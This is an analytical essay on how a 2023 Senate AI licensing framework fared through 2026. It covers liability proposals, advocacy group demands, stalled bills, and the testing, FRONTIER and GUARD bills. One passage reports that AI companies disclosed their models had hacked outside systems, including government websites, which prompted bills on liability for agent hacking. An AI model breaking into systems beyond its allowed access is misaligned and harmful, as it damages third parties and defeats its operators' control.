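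Everyone at the September hearing agreed that half measures were bad, but that agreement deserves a little suspicion. Smith told the senators that Hartzog was right about half measures, and Blumenthal closed by calling for "full measures, not half measures". When Senator Hirono asked what the phrase meant for a technology as widespread as AI, Smith conceded that they would have to define it. Hartzog later gave a test that would be harder for a company to endorse, saying that a half measure doesn't disrupt the financial incentives that created the problem. In the same answer, which was about deceptive election content, he applauded the framework for using "lots of different tools", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee record, but he did not say that those tools were strong enough.

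He told Senator Klobuchar that clear prohibitions on deceptive AI-generated political ads were critical, subject to constitutional protections for free speech. He later said he was nervous about banning all forms of political speech, though he worried that disclosure alone would not be enough. Dally thought that banning AI-generated content would set a dangerous precedent and preferred disclosure. Neither a license nor a duty of loyalty solves the problem of deceptive ads, since the person who makes one may have no relationship with the voters who see it.

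### Making companies pay for harm

Liability also goes beyond procedure, and it partly avoids regulatory capture. A company pays when it causes harm, so a careful startup does not have to pay to enter the market, apart from buying insurance. Because courts make the decisions, lawsuits had appealed to Hawley in May.

The Center for AI Policy, which also wanted licenses, made three proposals to strengthen the framework's liability provisions. The first was joint and several liability for tangible harm from advanced AI, which allows a victim to collect the full damages from any responsible party. Suppose a criminal with $50,000 uses a model to cause $10 million in damage, and a court finds that the developer was also at fault. The victims could recover the whole sum from the developer instead of a small share from the criminal. The group worried that developers would otherwise escape liability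 whenever the person who misused their model was poor.

The group also wanted Congress to state that developers of advanced general-purpose AI owe the public a duty of care. To win a negligence case, a victim normally has to show that the defendant had a duty to be careful and didn't meet it. Most states use several factors to decide whether that duty exists, and the group thought the results were too hard to predict. Hartzog also wanted a duty of care, but he combined it with a duty of loyalty. A developer can take every reasonable precaution against accidents and still design its product to exploit people.

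The third proposal was strict liability for developers whose models cause more than $100 million in tangible damage, such as deaths, injuries or destroyed property. Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove negligence. Courts usually judge negligence by comparing the defendant's conduct with accepted practice, and the Center for AI Policy argued that accepted practice in AI would be out of date within a few years. It added that when a system does this much damage, "it is fair to assume that the developer was careless".

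That assumption is too strong. A careful developer can be unlucky, and a model with hundreds of millions of users has more chances to do damage than one with a few thousand. A better defense of strict liability is that the developer, careless or not, is in the best position to prevent the harm or insure against it. Oddly, the threshold would also require victims of a $90 million accident to prove negligence, but not victims of a $110 million accident. The group did not specify whether many small losses would be added together to reach the threshold.

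The proposal is weakest against the disasters that most concerned the group. A company can't pay more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit deters a $1 trillion catastrophe little more than one that would merely bankrupt the company. This is a reason to require licenses as well, since a regulator can act before the harm occurs. Strict liability for tangible damage would also miss most of what concerned Hartzog. Someone wrongly refused a job by an algorithm has suffered no physical injury or property damage. The framework's private right of action would help that person more because it covers violations of privacy and civil rights.

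The Center for AI Policy cited a poll in which 73% of voters said AI companies should be liable for harms from their technology, and 11% said they should not. The poll is good evidence of public support for some form of liability, but it gives Congress little basis for judging joint liability or a $100 million threshold.

### What civil liberties and consumer groups wanted

Civil liberties and consumer groups made many demands of Congress in this period, often in response to other proposals. Blumenthal entered letters from the California Privacy Protection Agency, a state regulator, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit, into the record of the September hearing, but this does not show that either supported licensing. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called for "enforceable guardrails and comprehensive worker and civil rights protections" in response to a separate package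 from Schumer and other senators.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) gave the most detailed account of what it wanted from an AI law. Hartzog had cited EPIC in his testimony as one of three groups whose call for firm prohibitions he supported. In June 2024 it published Kara Williams's *AI Legislation Scorecard*, a rubric for judging state and federal bills. The scorecard does not mention the framework or licensing, so it shows only EPIC's general standards.

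Some of those standards resemble the framework's provisions. EPIC wanted a private right of action, notice when AI is used for important decisions, a right to human review, and enforcement powers for state attorneys general or another public body. On other points it asked for much more. Williams would have Congress ban emotion recognition, social scoring and one-to-many facial recognition, which compares a face with a database of many people. The facial recognition ban would rule out searching a crowd for suspects but not unlocking a phone with its owner's face.

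Under EPIC's proposal, independent auditors would also examine systems used for important decisions. A company that failed an audit would have to report the failure to the government and stop using the system until it fixed the problem. These requirements partly address Hartzog's complaint about box-checking. Enforcers could also order a company to delete algorithms built with unauthorized content and give up the profits. For a large company, that is a more serious threat than a fine it can treat as a business expense.

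EPIC and the framework differ most on personal data. EPIC wanted companies to collect and keep only what a specific product needs, and to delete the source data used for training within two years at most. The framework would give consumers control over their data without setting such a limit. Other groups wanted a privacy law first. At a Senate forum in November 2023, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told senators that passing legislation, ideally a comprehensive privacy law, was the most important step they could take to protect privacy from AI (Jain, 2023, *Statement of Samir Jain*). Chris Lewis, president of Public Knowledge, which campaigns for an open internet, also called a federal privacy law the first step. Such a law would apply to a company's data practices whether or not its models needed a license.

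## Why no bill enacting the whole framework advanced

To become law, a bill needs an agreed text, usually a committee's approval, and a majority in both chambers. The framework never got as far as an agreed text. Hawley and Blumenthal appear not to have introduced any bill containing all five of its parts, so senators never had to vote on one, in committee or on the floor. They turned some of the parts into separate bills, which stalled later in the process.

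### Why nobody wrote the full bill

Senator Kennedy said at the September 2023 hearing that Congress was "not nearly ready" to write a bill that looked deliberately designed, and that it was more likely to take "baby steps", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee record. He thought most senators had only a general impression that AI could greatly improve people's lives, if it didn't make them worse first.

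Kennedy proposed a short bill with Senator Brian Schatz that would give consumers a right to know when a machine had generated what they were reading or watching, and who owned the machine. The witnesses mostly liked the idea, but even this short bill raised complications. Smith didn't think people who used AI for a first draft should have to disclose it, and he pointed out that the Federalist Papers first appeared under a pseudonym. Kennedy had asked for a straight answer, but Hartzog said it depended on the context.

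A law based on the whole framework would have raised many more questions of this kind, including the ones about scope that Ossoff asked the witnesses. So Kennedy's explanation works well for 2023, but less well for later years, because in 2025 the two senators wrote a fairly precise bill on testing frontier models, and it did not advance either.

At the time, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was holding a separate series of closed forums with executives, researchers and campaigners. The process ended in May 2024 with a roadmap that left the Senate's committees to write the bills. The forums probably drew attention away from the framework, but they did not prevent any senator from introducing a bill, and Blumenthal had opened the September hearing by thanking Schumer for his support. The roadmap may have done more than the forums to discourage a single comprehensive law, because the framework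 combined communications law, export controls and private lawsuits, which belong to different committees.

Opponents of licensing were also becoming better organized. In May 2024, Politico reported on a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta that included Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch, whose network includes Americans for Prosperity. Its members argued that AI was more a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the House AI Task Force, had by then been talking to IBM and its allies for months. He told Politico that requiring licenses for frontier AI was "the wrong path" and that more of his colleagues had come to doubt the idea. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had once said frontier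 models "freaked" him out, now wanted to know what specific harm a law would prevent.

The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that lobbying changed minds. IBM had opposed a new agency since May 2023, and Obernolte may have agreed with it all along. Lieu and Obernolte also sat in the House, while the framework was a Senate proposal that had not yet become a bill. The campaign could have made the senators expect little support elsewhere, though that effect is hard to measure. Any influence it had did not last in every respect, since by 2026 Lieu and Obernolte were both sponsoring bills to regulate frontier AI.

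Lobbying on AI grew in 2023, but the figures don't show that companies used it against the framework. In *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, Public Citizen counted 3,410 relationships between clients and lobbyists on AI-related issues that year, up from 1,552 the year before. These involved 2,136 people, because someone with several clients was counted once for each. Public Citizen found that 85% of the total worked for corporate interests, so companies had many more people to put their case than campaigners did. But the count covers every AI-related issue, including self-driving cars, and technology companies accounted for only about a fifth of it. It also doesn't separate supporters of a proposal from opponents, and includes 60 lobbyists for Microsoft, which backed the framework, as well as 81 for the Chamber of Commerce.

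Republicans won the White House and the Senate in the 2024 election. But for the framework's first sixteen months, a Democrat was president, Democrats ran the Senate and Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee, so the election cannot explain why no bill enacting the whole framework advanced in that period. It mattered more for later bills, partly because Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who had already stopped one of Hawley and Blumenthal's bills, became chairman of the Commerce Committee.

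### The Section 230 bill

That bill was the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which the two senators introduced in June 2023, three months before the framework. According to Tech Policy Press's summary, it would remove Section 230's protection if the conduct behind a claim "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence".

In *Lawmakers' Rush to Introduce AI Regulation Produces Poorly Drafted Legislation*, NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, called the bill's definition of generative AI circular because it in effect defined the term as an AI system that generates media. It also warned that the bill would endanger autocorrect, content recommendations and search engines. NetChoice argued that existing law was enough, since a company that discriminates in hiring or lending is liable whether or not it used AI.

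The complaint about circularity is weak. According to Tech Policy Press, the definition covers systems that can produce novel text, images and other media from prompts or other data. This excludes many AI systems, such as one that only scores loan applications. NetChoice's complaint about breadth is stronger. Autocorrect does produce text from what a person types, and because the claim need only "involve" generative AI, a website might lose its protection for a comment a user wrote with a chatbot's help. The appeal to existing law is less convincing, because Section 230 can prevent a victim from using those laws against an online service.

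In December 2023 civil liberties groups joined the industry in opposing the bill. The think tank TechFreedom organized a letter telling Senate leaders that the bill would threaten free expression, content moderation and innovation, according to Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023). The signers included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Americans for Prosperity and the technology industry group Chamber of Progress. The first two often criticize technology companies, so their signatures are better evidence that the bill had a real problem than NetChoice's statement is.

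Hawley tried to pass it anyway on December 13 by unanimous consent, which any senator can block by objecting. Cruz objected, noting that no committee had considered the bill. He said that Section 230 was too broad but that he would rather reform it than rescind it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hawley's attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023). Hawley answered that he just wanted to "open up the courtroom doors" to parents. Cruz's objection doesn't show how the other senators would have voted, but he had an easy reason to stop the bill because it had skipped the committee stage, where members could have narrowed the definition.

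### From a license to a testing program

Hawley and Blumenthal came closest to reviving the framework's licensing requirement in September 2025, when they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. The bill would create a Department of Energy program to test frontier models. The table compares the bill with the framework.

| Provision | 2023 framework | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
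| Models covered | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses | Any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations |
| Regulator | An independent oversight body | The Department of Energy |
| Developer's duties | Register, and maintain programs for risk management, testing, data governance and incident reporting | Take part in the department's program, and hand over code, training data and model weights on request |
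| Condition for release | A license, with no stated grounds for refusal | Compliance with the duties above |
| Penalty | None specified | At least $1 million a day |
| Lawsuits by injured people | A private right of action, with no Section 230 protection | No provision |
| Duration | No end date | Seven years, unless Congress renews it |

A developer would have to take part in the program before releasing a covered model. The department would test the model and send the developer a report on the risks, but nothing in the text would stop the developer from releasing a model that did badly. The senators deferred the question of licenses by requiring the Energy Secretary to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within 360 days, including any licensing requirements, and to update the plan every year. The department would also develop options for dealing with artificial superintelligence,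 up to "potential nationalization", which is much more drastic than anything in the framework.

The bill is narrower than the framework because it omits facial recognition and other high-risk uses unless the underlying model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, but outside estimates are mostly below that threshold, so the bill probably wouldn't cover the one model that the senators named in 2023. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. This would be much slower than the adjustable thresholds that the Center for AI Policy had asked for.

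The bill is tougher in other ways. The department could demand model weights, while the framework asked developers only to register information. Publishing an open-source model would count as releasing it. But the ban on release would not apply to a model that a company uses only internally. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluation group Apollo Research, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that Congress should require embedded evaluations during development and internal use. This kind of bill would not fully cover those stages.

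Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), an early blog post on the bill, acknowledged that the bill gave the department no direct power to regulate developers. But because the department could demand information and developers would pay a penalty for refusing, the post called the testing program "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow. It also noted that the bill, like the framework, provided no new funding.

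The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, where it remained as of June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Cruz chaired that committee, and neither Hawley nor Blumenthal could schedule a vote there.

Senator Josh Hawley got further with the GUARD Act, a bill about children. It would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. The bill resembles the framework's "strict limits" on generative AI for children and its right to know when one is dealing with AI. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to his office's announcement, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Civil liberties and privacy advocates objected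 to language they considered too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar in May, which made it available for a floor vote.

The contrast between the two bills suggests that a bill's committee affects its chances, since Hawley and Blumenthal both sat on Judiciary. The subject must have helped too, because few senators want to vote against protecting children from chatbots, and parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the committee's vote.

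### The federal proposals of 2026

Congress became more interested in frontier models in late summer 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems, including government websites. Several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had also spoken publicly about their fears of existential risk. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders demanding a vote on their testing bill, arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

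Their letter met resistance from Hawley's own party. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election, and said Congress should "not smother American innovation". President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. The House also had a backlog of AI bills, and none of the eleven that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026).

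The White House preferred voluntary promises. At the end of September, executives signed a commitment to safety controls and audits that Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). At a hearing the next day, most Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee emphasized competition with China. Blumenthal urged support for the testing bill, and other Democrats called for mandatory safety standards. By then, party opposition explained the lack of progress much better than it had in 2023.

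Hawley also returned to lawsuits in a bill with Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. It would make AI companies and users criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Roll Call said Hawley's plan would hold developers liable for recklessly designing an agent and users liable for recklessly deploying one. This is much narrower than the framework's right to sue over privacy and civil rights, and recklessness is normally harder for victims to prove than negligence. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that state tort law could already support such cases, but he encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability.

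The main House proposal came from Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. They revised it, and in July Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In comments that Capitol Releases published, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies, praised the bill's auditing rules and narrower override of state laws.

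The FRONTIER Act does contain licenses, but the Commerce Department would issue them to the private organizations that assess the largest developers. An assessor would have to be independent of the AI industry, and could lose its license if it failed to catch a dangerous model. It would judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. In 2023, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute wanted a similar test, but applied by the government before release. The bill covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it to account for more efficient algorithms.

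Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate bill that would give the government more control. It would impose a duty of care on frontier developers and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed these terms from Reuters, which cited aides and others close to the talks. The senators had not published a text and were still discussing how strong the blocking power should be. A company could challenge a decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws, whereas the framework would have enlisted state attorneys general to enforce federal ones.

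A power to block releases is weaker than a power to license them. Under licensing, a company has to wait until the government agrees, but under a blocking power it can go ahead unless the government objects in time. An understaffed regulator would therefore delay releases under licensing and miss dangerous models under a blocking power.

Anthropic wanted to make it harder for the government to block a model. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that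 the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

Dario Amodei went further the next month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training would let the government intervene earlier than the license to deploy that Smith had favored, at about the stage where Larsen had wanted licensing to begin. But developers would not all need a permit before they started training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, still called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Critics had made the same charge against licensing in 2023.

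By early December 2026 Congress had enacted neither the testing bill nor the FRONTIER Act. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
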